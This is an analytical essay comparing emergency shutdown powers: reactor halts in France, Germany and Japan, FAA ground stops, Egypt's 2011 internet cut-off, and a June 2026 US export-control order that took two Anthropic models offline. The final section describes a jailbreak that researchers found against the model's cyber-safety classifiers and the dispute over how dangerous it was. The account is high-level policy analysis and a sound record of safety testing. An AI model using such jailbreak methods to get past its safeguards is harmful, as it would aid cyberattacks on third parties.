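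ASN (2017) counted eighteen reactors with suspect parts, made by either Creusot Forge in France or the Japan Casting and Forging Corporation (JCFC). In April 2016, ASN asked EDF to justify keeping the steam generators in service and to test them at each reactor's next planned shutdown. EDF could keep running the reactors at that stage.

ASN changed its mind after tests at two reactors in the Tricastin plant found more carbon in the JCFC parts than EDF had predicted, and nobody could explain why. EDF's general safety argument assumed that the parts it hadn't tested resembled those it had, and ASN could no longer rely on that assumption.

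ASN's *Décision no 2016-DC-0572* (18 October 2016) required EDF to carry out tests at five reactors (Fessenheim 1, Tricastin 2 and 4, Gravelines 4 and Civaux 1) within three months, without waiting for the next refuelling stop. The tests required shutting the reactors down, although the decision did not explicitly order a shutdown. EDF could choose when to shut down each reactor within the three months, but under Article 4 it needed ASN's consent to restart.

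ASN had first given EDF 72 hours to comment on the plan, and EDF replied on 17 October that it would meet the deadline. This may not have been a real consultation, since ASN had evidently made up its mind, but it put EDF's answer on record before the decision took effect. Officials in the German state of Hesse had skipped this step in 2011.

IRSN (2016), the public institute that gave ASN technical advice, said the stopped reactors could restart as long as the new measurements didn't undermine EDF's assumptions. ASN then accepted EDF's general safety case for its 900-megawatt reactors, subject to several requests (ASN, *Situation of the steam generators*). By mid-January 2017, ASN had approved restarts for nine of the twelve reactors with suspect JCFC parts (ASN, *Carbon concentration anomaly in the steel*, 2017).

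On 11 January EDF asked for two more weeks to carry out the tests at Tricastin 2 because a cold spell was about to strain the electricity grid. ASN considered the delay acceptable for safety and moved the deadline to 3 February. EDF also asked to postpone the tests at Civaux 1 until the end of March, and ASN was still studying that request.

The postponement shows a practical limit on shutdowns, separate from the regulator's legal powers. France gets most of its electricity from reactors, so shutting them down carries its own dangers, particularly in January. The staggered deadline let ASN adjust the timing. If ASN had believed that a channel head might fail within days, it would have had to weigh that risk against the serious risks of an immediate shutdown.

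Another French reactor, Fessenheim 2, could not run because ASN had suspended the certificate for one of its steam generators in July 2016, after irregularities emerged in the component's manufacturing records. The government confirmed in a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale that the reactor would stay shut until ASN lifted the suspension. The operating licence remained in place, but EDF could not use it without an approved steam generator.

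### Germany's three-month moratorium

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Within days Angela Merkel's government decided to stop Germany's oldest reactors for three months while experts reviewed the safety of every German plant.

German states supervise reactors and their licences on the federal government's behalf, so five state governments had to take part in the shutdown. According to the federal government's answers in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zur Rolle der Bundesregierung bei der vorübergehenden Abschaltung deutscher Alt-Atomkraftwerke* (2015), Merkel's government and the state premiers agreed on the shutdown on 15 March. The federal environment ministry sent the states a letter on 16 March, and state ministries issued orders between 16 and 18 March.

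The plan covered seven reactors: Biblis A and B, Neckarwestheim 1, Philippsburg 1, Isar 1, Unterweser and Brunsbüttel. An eighth, Krümmel, was already in a long shutdown and never restarted. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* gives the lost capacity as 8,336 megawatts, including Krümmel. Only five of the eight were generating power when the orders arrived. Biblis B was down for maintenance, so its order forbade a restart, and Brunsbüttel had not run since 2007. E.ON, RWE and EnBW operated the five that had to stop.

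The states relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act. It lets the supervising authority order an operator to end a condition that could endanger life, health or property through radiation, and it specifically allows a temporary halt to operations. The authority does not have to prove an actual danger. The government argued that suspecting a danger was enough, and that officials could do so as long as there was justified uncertainty about whether damage could occur.

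Schulze (2011), in *Rechtsfragen zum „Atom-Moratorium“ der Bundesregierung*, agreed that suspicion could suffice but thought the order would probably fail in court. He argued that the suspicion had to concern the particular plant, but nothing in the German reactors had changed on 11 March, and the states had not identified a weakness in any of them that the Japanese accident had revealed. If officials had decided to tolerate less risk, they were making a choice that belonged to the legislature.

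He also criticized selecting the reactors by age. An older plant may well be more dangerous, but the authorities needed to connect its age to something learned from Fukushima, such as a weaker emergency power supply. Otherwise they had no good reason to stop an older plant and let a newer one run.

His argument that the shutdown couldn't remove the danger is less convincing, because a shutdown would have reduced the danger even without eliminating it. He pointed out that the Fukushima reactors were not running when the disaster happened and that a stopped reactor still needs cooling. That's true, but a reactor that stopped weeks ago needs much less cooling than one that stopped an hour ago, and its operators have more time to restore power.

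In 1979 the NRC could identify a specific method in one computer program and list the plants that had used it. German officials based their decision on an alarming accident in another country and the ages of the plants. Their concern may have been justified, but Section 19(3) required evidence about each plant, and three days of political negotiation had produced none.

### What the courts decided, and when

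In Germany, unlike in the United States, a lawsuit against a shutdown order normally suspends it until the court rules. An authority can prevent this by expressly ordering immediate enforcement, but the states had not done so in March. The operators still made surprisingly little use of lawsuits to keep their reactors running, and the reactors shut down because the operators complied.

RWE sued on 1 April 2011. The federal government told parliament that it had written to the states ten days after the suit, recommending that they order immediate enforcement if necessary. Biblis A nevertheless stayed off. The three-month orders for Biblis expired on 18 June, and on 6 August a new law permanently ended the right to run the reactors covered by the moratorium.

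RWE kept its case going and asked the court for a declaration that the orders had been unlawful. On 27 February 2013 Hesse's higher administrative court agreed. The Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), a report by the state parliament's committee of inquiry, gives the court's two grounds, either of which would have been enough:

- **Procedure.** The state environment ministry had not properly heard RWE before issuing the orders.
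- **Substance.** The ministry had not met the conditions of section 19(3). It had also failed to use its own discretion properly, and had imposed a disproportionate measure.

Hesse tried to appeal, but the Federal Administrative Court turned it down. Gärditz's *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit* dates the decision to 20 December 2013. World Nuclear News quotes the court as calling the failure to consult RWE "a substantial procedural error". That error alone made the orders unlawful, so the court didn't need to decide how much suspicion section 19(3) requires.

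Hesse could easily have heard RWE before issuing the orders. Its officials had the federal letter for two days beforehand, and the inquiry report shows that they discussed whether to hear the company. A telephone call and a one-day deadline might have fixed the procedural fault. ASN gave EDF three days in 2016, and NRC staff telephoned Virginia Electric twice before the 1979 orders. However, a hearing would not have made up for the lack of evidence about the plants.

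E.ON, RWE and EnBW later sought a total of €882 million in compensation, according to a television report that members of parliament cited in 2015. EnBW's share was €261 million, but the regional court in Bonn dismissed its claim in April 2016. Lang and Lang (2016) report in *EnBW* that the court considered the shutdown order unlawful, partly because the state had adopted a decision made by others without exercising its own judgement. The court nevertheless rejected the claim because EnBW had never challenged the order. A lawsuit would have suspended it and let both of EnBW's reactors keep running, so the company could not accept the shutdown and claim compensation afterwards.

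EnBW had argued that a lawsuit might have lost it customers and damaged its reputation. The judges regarded these as business considerations that didn't excuse its failure to sue. Lang and Lang also point out that public bodies in Baden-Württemberg, the state that had ordered the shutdown, owned the company. DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim* reports that E.ON lost a similar case later that year.

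RWE was in a stronger position because it had sued within weeks. After winning against Hesse, it sought €235 million. That claim was still pending in April 2016, when DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* reported that RWE had a fair chance of a settlement, citing people familiar with the matter.

The reactors were off within days, and by the time the orders ran out, parliament was about to close them permanently. The final ruling came almost three years after the halt, too late to affect it, as had also happened with the American ban on foreign DC-10s. The legal basis may therefore seem to have hardly mattered.

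That conclusion depends on how the companies behaved. If they had all sued on 17 March, their lawsuits would have suspended the orders, and the states would have had to order immediate enforcement and defend it before a judge within weeks. The states might well have lost on the evidence they had. A sound legal basis therefore matters most when an operator intends to fight. It also matters when a halt has to last, because the defects in a hurried order remain. In this case, they exposed taxpayers to claims of hundreds of millions of euros.

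Merkel's government would have done better to obtain voluntary shutdowns for a few weeks, which the companies seemed willing to accept, and ask parliament for a new law in the meantime. Parliament did pass such a law by August, so this was feasible, though one company might have refused to shut down voluntarily.

### Why Chubu Electric agreed to stop Hamaoka

Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, did roughly that two months after Fukushima. The Hamaoka plant stands on the Pacific coast southwest of Tokyo, near where government experts estimated an 87% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 within thirty years. On 6 May 2011, Kan publicly asked the owner, Chubu Electric Power, to stop all the plant's reactors until it had built better defences against a tsunami.

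Kan acknowledged that he was making a request and had no clear legal power to order the shutdown. Japanese law let officials act against a reactor that broke the technical standards, but Hamaoka met the standards then in force, which had not yet been updated to reflect what Fukushima had revealed. Chubu's directors met the next day without reaching a decision, then agreed on 9 May. The company stopped unit 4 on 13 May and unit 5 on 14 May. Unit 3 was already off for an inspection.

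Several circumstances made the request effective. Kan had to persuade only one board of directors to shut down one plant, which had two reactors running. He appealed on television while the country was watching another utility struggle with three melted reactor cores. If Chubu had refused and the earthquake had come, its directors would have had to explain why they ignored a specific warning from the prime minister.

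Chubu could also agree more easily than some of its competitors because it got a smaller share of its electricity from nuclear power than most large Japanese utilities. Even so, its directors were accountable to shareholders, and the company sought assurances from the industry minister, including that it could restart the reactors once it had finished the new defences.

The licensing system probably helped too, even though Kan didn't use it. Japanese reactors had to stop regularly for inspection, and their owners needed the cooperation of national officials, and in practice of local governors, to restart them. A company that defied the prime minister in May would need his government's goodwill by the next inspection at the latest. It's impossible to measure how much this influenced Chubu's directors, but a firm that expected no further dealings with the state would have had less reason to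 agree.

A request has advantages in an emergency. Kan didn't need to wait for a new law or prove that an existing legal provision applied, and Chubu had no order to challenge in court. But this informality also left outsiders with little protection, because Kan didn't have to meet any standard of evidence. Critics asked why he had singled out Hamaoka when other plants also stood on dangerous coasts. Kan would also have had no quick way to respond if Chubu had changed its mind.

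In 2012, Japan's parliament created a nuclear regulator with a new power to apply updated safety standards to existing reactors and order any that fell short to stop operating.

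## Air traffic control and Egypt's internet, two services run by few operators

An airline that ignores a grounding order still has aircraft that can fly, and a power company that ignores the loss of its licence still has a working reactor. Some activities are easier to stop because every use needs someone else's cooperation. An airliner needs a controller's clearance before each flight, and a message to a foreign website needs a network operator to carry it across the border. If the controller or operator stops cooperating, the flight or message is stopped, even if the user would have defied an order.

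Such operators are gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, and a government that wants to use them must be able to command them. The US government runs air traffic control itself, whereas Egypt's government had to instruct a handful of internet companies in January 2011.

### Clearances and the power over airspace

Airliners nearly always fly under *instrument flight rules*, under which pilots navigate by their instruments and controllers on the ground keep the aircraft apart. The Code of Federal Regulations' *ATC clearance and flight plan required* (2018) forbids flying this way in controlled airspace without first filing a flight plan and receiving a clearance from air traffic control.

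A clearance is a form of prior permission, but unlike a type certificate it covers only one flight. Controllers can stop departures by ceasing to issue clearances, which airlines can't get from anyone else.

The FAA's authority over airspace comes from section 40103 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Sovereignty and use of airspace*. The section gives the federal government exclusive sovereignty over American airspace and makes the FAA's head responsible for assigning its use, by regulation or order, to keep flying safe and efficient. The FAA's head may change or revoke an assignment "when required in the public interest" and, in consultation with the defence secretary, may establish national defence areas and ban civil aircraft the FAA cannot identify, locate and control there.

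The same section gives American citizens a public right of transit through the navigable airspace, so the FAA can't treat flying as a favour it grants. But it can use its power to assign airspace even when no aircraft is faulty and no airline has done anything wrong. Its orders against an aircraft design, by contrast, rest on some concern about the design.

### How a ground stop works

The usual tool for holding departures is a *ground stop*, which keeps every aircraft that meets some criterion from taking off. According to the FAA's *Ground Stop(s)*, a chapter of its traffic management rules, the criterion may be an airport, a piece of airspace or a type of equipment, so a stop could cover all departures to San Francisco, for example. A ground stop overrides every other traffic measure, and controllers may not release an aircraft without the approval of whoever started the stop.

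A local facility can start a ground stop on its own if all the facilities affected lie within its area and it doesn't expect the problem to last more than 30 minutes. The Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Virginia must approve any extension, and it also issues national ground stops.

The FAA must consider less restrictive measures before ordering a national stop. If there is time, the Command Center discusses the plan with the facilities and airlines concerned. It then sends an advisory that gives the reason, the facilities included, the time of the next update and the probability of an extension. Regional control centres pass the information to the facilities below them. The Command Center ends the stop by sending another advisory.

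So a nationwide ground stop takes only one order. Hundreds of people have to carry it out, but they already work within a single chain of command and routinely handle smaller ground stops. On 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney, the Command Center's national operations manager, used the same chain to order every aircraft in American skies to land at the nearest airport, and about 4,500 soon did.

### The nationwide stop of 11 January 2023

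The next nationwide halt was caused by a problem with the FAA's Notice to Air Missions (NOTAM) system. Before a flight, crews check the system's notices for closed runways, broken navigation aids and similar hazards. Part of the system ran on thirty-year-old software.

The system became unreliable late on 10 January. Nolen later told a Senate committee, in *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen*, that contractors had accidentally deleted files while trying to synchronise the live database with a backup. Technicians tried switching to a backup database and worked through the night. By early morning the system appeared to have recovered, but the notices still had formatting problems, and FAA managers decided to rebuild the databases.

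At about 7:15 a.m. Eastern time, as the morning rush approached, Billy Nolen, then the acting head of the FAA, consulted the airlines and safety experts and paused all departures in the United States. According to the agency's log of public statements (FAA, 2023), flights were leaving Newark and Atlanta again by 8:15 because those areas had become congested, and the agency announced at 8:50 that it had lifted the stop. Nolen testified that it ended at 9:07, so the halt lasted between 95 and 112 minutes.

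GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, counts over 1,300 cancelled flights and almost 10,000 delayed ones. Some airlines took several days to recover fully. According to Fortune (2023), airlines had scheduled more than 21,000 flights that day, so they cancelled roughly 6% and delayed nearly half. A two-hour halt mostly postpones activity, and much of the damage comes from aircraft and crews ending up in the wrong places.

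Some of the remaining flights were deliberately allowed. Fortune reports that military flights and some medical flights continued. Aircraft already in the air could also fly on to their destinations, since a ground stop affects only departures. A ground stop is therefore less drastic than the 2001 order, and much safer if nothing is wrong with the aircraft.

The FAA stopped the country's air traffic that morning because one of its own databases had failed and the backups had not solved the problem. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded a plan within a week for a completely separate backup, according to the committee's *Cantwell Calls for "True Redundancy"* (2023). The FAA later assessed all 138 of its air traffic control systems and rated 51 unsustainable, according to GAO. A service that can halt a whole activity on command can also halt it by accident,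 and any plan to build a new chokepoint carries that risk.

### Reducing traffic without stopping it

The FAA can also use its power over airspace to reduce flights without stopping them all. In autumn 2025 air traffic controllers had to work without pay because Congress had not passed a budget. Starting on 7 November, the FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines to cut their scheduled domestic flights at 40 busy airports by 4%. The cut was to rise to 10% a week later. The order also allowed commercial space launches only at night.

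The FAA cited section 40103 together with the two provisions it had used against the 737 MAX. Its evidence was fairly general. The agency pointed to voluntary safety reports, rising delays and signs of stress in its safety data, but not to an accident.

This order worked more like ordinary regulation than a ground stop. The airlines chose which flights to cancel and sent the FAA a list every day, and the agency could reject a list that hurt small communities too much. Large carriers risked a penalty of up to $75,000 for each flight above the limit. The FAA needed the airlines' help because withholding clearances would have been a crude way to remove one flight in ten, and passengers would have learned at the gate that their flights weren't leaving. By the time the agency cancelled the order, it had lowered the required reduction to 3%, according to the FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order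 Establishing Operating Limitations*.

### Europe's ash cloud of April 2010

Each European state controls its own airspace, so Europe had no equivalent of Nolen when the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted on 14 April 2010. Wind carried ash, which can damage jet engines, across the continent. Authorities in more than 20 countries closed their airspace one after another as the cloud moved, shutting some 300 airports, FlightGlobal reported.

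*The European Volcanic Ash Crisis* (Alemanno, 2010) describes closures that lasted six days. Airlines cancelled more than 100,000 flights, and about ten million passengers could not travel. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, cites similar totals for 15 to 22 April from Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic.

The separate decisions still halted most flights. At the peak, on 17 and 18 April, traffic was down 79%, from a normal level of about 28,000 flights a day to about 5,900. Many of the remaining flights were presumably in places the ash had not reached. Alemanno explains that most of the authorities followed the same safety protocols from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. As with the 737 MAX, separate regulators can act almost as one if they see the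 same danger and apply similar rules.

They had more trouble deciding when to reopen airspace, because the protocols gave them a reason to close it but no agreed level of ash at which an engine could safely run. According to the CAA's *A history of ash and aviation*, the British regulator began holding conference calls on 16 April with almost 100 organisations about whether aircraft could tolerate slightly more ash than ICAO's guidance allowed. European airspace began to reopen on 20 April. More ash caused disruption in May, including the closure of seven Spanish airports on the 9th, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

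European governments then set up the European Aviation Crisis Coordination Cell in 2010. The European Commission and Eurocontrol chair it jointly, and it includes air traffic providers. ReliefWeb reports that the governments also sped up plans to make Eurocontrol the *network manager*, with a leading role in coordinating the response to future crises.

These reforms did not create a European ground stop. *Five years on from the Ash Cloud Crisis, what's changed?*, by Britain's main air traffic provider, NATS, describes the cell's job as giving good advice to national decision-makers. It also says that in another ash cloud, airlines could decide for themselves whether to fly, and NATS would guide them around the ash. Europe centralised advice, while Britain gave individual airlines part of the decision. Letting airlines decide may well be sensible for ash, since they have strong reasons to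 protect their engines and passengers, but it would make a complete halt harder to achieve because more organisations would have to agree to one.

### Egypt's cut-off of January 2011

Egypt's government had to work through companies to shut down the internet. Most of the country went offline shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, three days after mass protests began against President Hosni Mubarak.

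The companies could disconnect their customers without cutting any cables. Networks use the *Border Gateway Protocol* (BGP) to tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach. When a Cairo provider announces a route to a block of addresses, networks abroad pass the announcement on and use it to direct data to those addresses. If the provider withdraws the announcement, the networks abroad delete the route within minutes. The customers' computers and the cables still work, but traffic from abroad no longer has a path to the customers.

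Telecom Egypt, Vodafone, Link Egypt, Etisalat Misr and other providers withdrew their routes one after another within about 15 minutes. This removed about 3,500 routes, roughly 90% of Egypt's total. The share of users who lost service may have been different, because one route can lead to a few hundred addresses or to many thousands.

One major provider, Noor Group, stayed connected until 31 January, perhaps because its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange. *Can your country be knocked out of the Internet?* cites an assessment by Renesys, an American company that monitored internet routing, that Mubarak's government needed several days to find and cut the last connections but that the blackout "succeeded" in the end. Even then, some Egyptians got online by dialing providers abroad with old modems over telephone lines. The main providers reconnected on 2 February, about five and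 a half days after they had gone offline.

Article 67 of Egypt's 2003 telecommunications law let state authorities take over the administration of any operator's networks in several kinds of emergency, including national security cases. Vodafone said at the time that the authorities had the right to order a shutdown and that it had to comply. The company was British, but its masts, staff and licence were in Egypt, which made it hard to refuse.

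A government can use these legal powers against its own citizens as easily as against a dangerous machine. The American rules at least require the FAA to consider milder measures before ordering a national ground stop. Egypt's Article 67 helped make the internet cut-off fast, but it also let the officials who wanted to invoke it largely decide what counted as national security.

### Counting the providers at a country's border

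Syria disappeared from the internet for 52 hours in late 2012. The company Renesys then asked why some countries are so easy to disconnect. In slides, its co-founder presents the "provider diversity" hypothesis, which is that a country should be easier to cut off when fewer organisations connect it directly to foreign networks (Cowie, 2013).

Renesys used the global routing table to count each country's "frontier" providers, the domestic companies that connect directly to foreign providers. It excluded companies that only sell access at home and rely on another company's link abroad. It then sorted the countries into four groups.

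| Frontier providers | Renesys's assessment | Countries and territories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Severe risk | 61 | Syria, Libya, Cuba, North Korea |
| 3 to 9 | Significant risk | 72 | Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Uganda |
| 10 to 40 | Fairly low risk | 58 | China |
| More than 40 | Extremely resistant | About 32 | United States, Canada, Netherlands |

*The Countries Most Vulnerable To an Internet Shutdown*, a post by Sparrowvsrevolution on the technology forum Slashdot, gives the figure for the first group. The first two groups together make up about 60% of the total, so in most of the world a government would have had to instruct fewer than ten companies.

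For the second group, Renesys judged that disconnection "wouldn't be trivial, but it wouldn't be all that difficult". In the third, a determined government might manage it over days or weeks but would struggle to sustain it. In the fourth, a government could badly impair service by shutting down the large providers, but many independent paths to the outside would remain, according to the Renesys text in Gizmodo's *Could an Internet Blackout Happen in Your Country?*. Too much activity would continue for a rapid national blackout.

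The reasoning is plausible, and Egypt and Syria fit it, but the classification doesn't test it. Renesys based the risk ratings on the provider counts, so the ratings aren't evidence that the counts matter. A test would compare how long disconnection took and how much traffic survived in countries whose governments tried to disconnect them. It would have to account for the possibility that authoritarian governments both license fewer providers and order more shutdowns.

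*The Internet's Weakest Links* (2013) notes that Renesys rated China at low risk, although the Chinese government had blacked out the province of Xinjiang for ten months in 2009 and 2010. The number of providers at the national border is a poor guide to the risk of a regional shutdown. It also doesn't reflect how willing the companies are to obey. Ten firms that fear the same ministry may be easier to instruct than two that would go to court.

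Companies that look independent may also share cables or buildings, and then the number of facilities matters more than the number of firms. In July 2025 a fire in one telephone exchange, the Ramses exchange in central Cairo, disrupted internet and telephone services in much of Egypt. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, points out that Renesys considered only one scenario, a government forcing local operators to shut their international links, and that an attacker might have other targets and other aims, such as eavesdropping.

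### Recent shutdowns and satellite links

Governments can still disconnect whole countries from the internet. The Taliban cut off Afghanistan for about two days from 29 September 2025, and Iran imposed a nationwide blackout in January 2026 during mass protests.

Satellite links have made such a blackout harder to complete. A user's dish can send data to a satellite, which passes it to a ground station in another country or to another satellite. The data bypasses domestic providers, so a government order to every company in Renesys's count would not stop it. During the Iranian blackout, some people stayed online through smuggled terminals for Starlink, the satellite network owned by the American company SpaceX. The authorities jammed signals and searched for dishes. This is slower than telephoning a few providers because they have to find each terminal separately. Terminals were also scarce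 and expensive, so most Iranians had no access to one.

The dishes do share an operator. Starlink can refuse to serve a terminal just as an Egyptian provider could withdraw a route, and in October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. A government trying to black out its own country would need only one more order to cover Starlink. But whether it can enforce that order depends on Farrell and Newman's requirement, jurisdiction over the hub, and SpaceX is in the United States. Iran can ask SpaceX to switch off the terminals on Iranian territory, but it has far less power to compel the company than the American government does.

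Starlink also has the weakness that the NOTAM failure exposed in American aviation. On 24 July 2025 a fault in the software that runs its core network disconnected users around the world for about two and a half hours.

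## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Starlink can disconnect a terminal anywhere because every terminal needs the company's network. People who use a closed-weight AI model depend on its developer in much the same way. In June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a single letter, and within five hours two of its models, among the world's most capable, were unavailable in every country.

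The letter was an export-control notice about foreign users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced models). Anthropic obeyed the letter, although the law may not have allowed this use of export controls.

### Four days from launch to shutdown

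Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so it was very important that Fable 5's classifiers worked.

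Anthropic was already on bad terms with the Trump administration. In February the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also cites a Washington Post report of a dispute over who could use an earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly wanted emergency export controls before Fable came out.

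Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, set off the final dispute. Its researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

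Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m. Eastern time the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat". A source at Anthropic told Axios the caller gave no further details. The deadline passed at 2:30 with both models still running. Naoto Kan's request had been enough to stop the Hamaoka reactors in 2011, but this one failed, and the government turned to a legal power.

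The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that night after realising he would have to take the models offline. Lutnick answered that this was the goal, a US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

The software developer Simon Willison timed the cut-off. He wrote in a blog post, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), that he could still use Fable at 9:01 p.m. He then ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58, and the next attempt failed at 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Anthropic was still arguing with officials for part of that time, so the technical work may have taken much less.

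### How a rule about nationality stopped everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. It normally does this through published regulations. BIS can act faster by privately telling a single company, in an *"is informed" letter*, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public comment.

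The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters usually concerned particular customers. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

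An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement where none existed. On Friday afternoon Anthropic could lawfully offer Fable to customers in most of the world. By evening it needed a licence it did not have to serve any foreigner, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties. The FAA could ground the DC-10 by suspending a certificate because the manufacturer had needed one from the start. By contrast, Lutnick imposed the licence requirement three days after Fable had gone on sale, and Anthropic had to stop while it sought approval.

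NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The sentence also covered *deemed exports*, in which a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign, but a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa does, so the letter applied to some of Anthropic's own employees.

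Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests came in. It said that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Many of them may have used it through other companies' software, which sends requests to the model automatically, so Anthropic could not easily have known who they were. It shut off access for everyone to be sure that it served no foreigners.

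The worldwide halt thus depended on Anthropic not having verified its users' nationality. If it had, it could have obeyed the letter and kept Fable running for Americans, and Lutnick would not have got the complete shutdown he wanted. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. If developers build such controls, a similar letter may cause a much smaller shutdown.

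### Cutting off access through the cloud

Customers could reach the models through other companies as well as through Anthropic's own website and API. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, had announced at launch that its customers could use Fable through Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also offered it, and programmers could select it in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary.

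Lutnick addressed his letter to Amodei, and Anthropic passed the instruction on. At 9:26 p.m., AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions" (notice preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). The same day, GitHub (2026) suspended Fable in every version of Copilot, citing Anthropic's announcement.

The government needed to send only one order because these companies followed Anthropic's instructions. They had little reason to refuse, since they were selling another company's product, and a cloud provider that kept serving it to foreigners might have faced an export-control case itself. If all three large cloud providers had insisted on their own orders, the government would still have needed to send only four.

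Anthropic's other models kept running throughout. The error message that Willison received even told him to use one of them, Claude Opus 4.8.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter justified the order by citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave little evidence for this. Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries, so the concern makes most sense if officials expected foreign agents to get around that block and then use the jailbreak.

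David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. He wrote that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that he had refused. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

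Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. It also said nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, although the US and British governments and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards.

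Anthropic later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. In one case in the report, Fable had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions a system's defenders would ask. She thought the government's response was out of proportion.

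If a much weaker model can do the same thing, withdrawing Fable removes very little danger. This is a strong reply to the examples in Amazon's report, but a weaker one to the worry that someone could extend the technique to tasks only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake, having recently filed to go public. The government published no test results. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but he referred questions about the analysis to another part of the Commerce Department.

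The two sides disagreed about whether the government had cleared Fable for release. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed explicit approval, while a source close to the company had said only that it gave notice several times and officials did not object. An aircraft manufacturer can settle such a question by producing its type certificate, but for AI, an executive order of 2 June had only called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show their models to the government up to 30 days before release.

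Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order met none of those principles. In an essay earlier that month, Amodei had argued for such a power, with outside assessment of the models and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic was the first company to face a halt without either safeguard.

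### The terms of the models' return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, talks ended two days later with the controls still in place and no agreed next step. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

The letter's open-ended wording made this harder to resolve. An airworthiness directive normally specifies the repairs an aircraft needs before it can fly again, but on 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, had to ask Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the restriction and who would decide. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), contained twelve questions, including whether the capability was unique to Anthropic.

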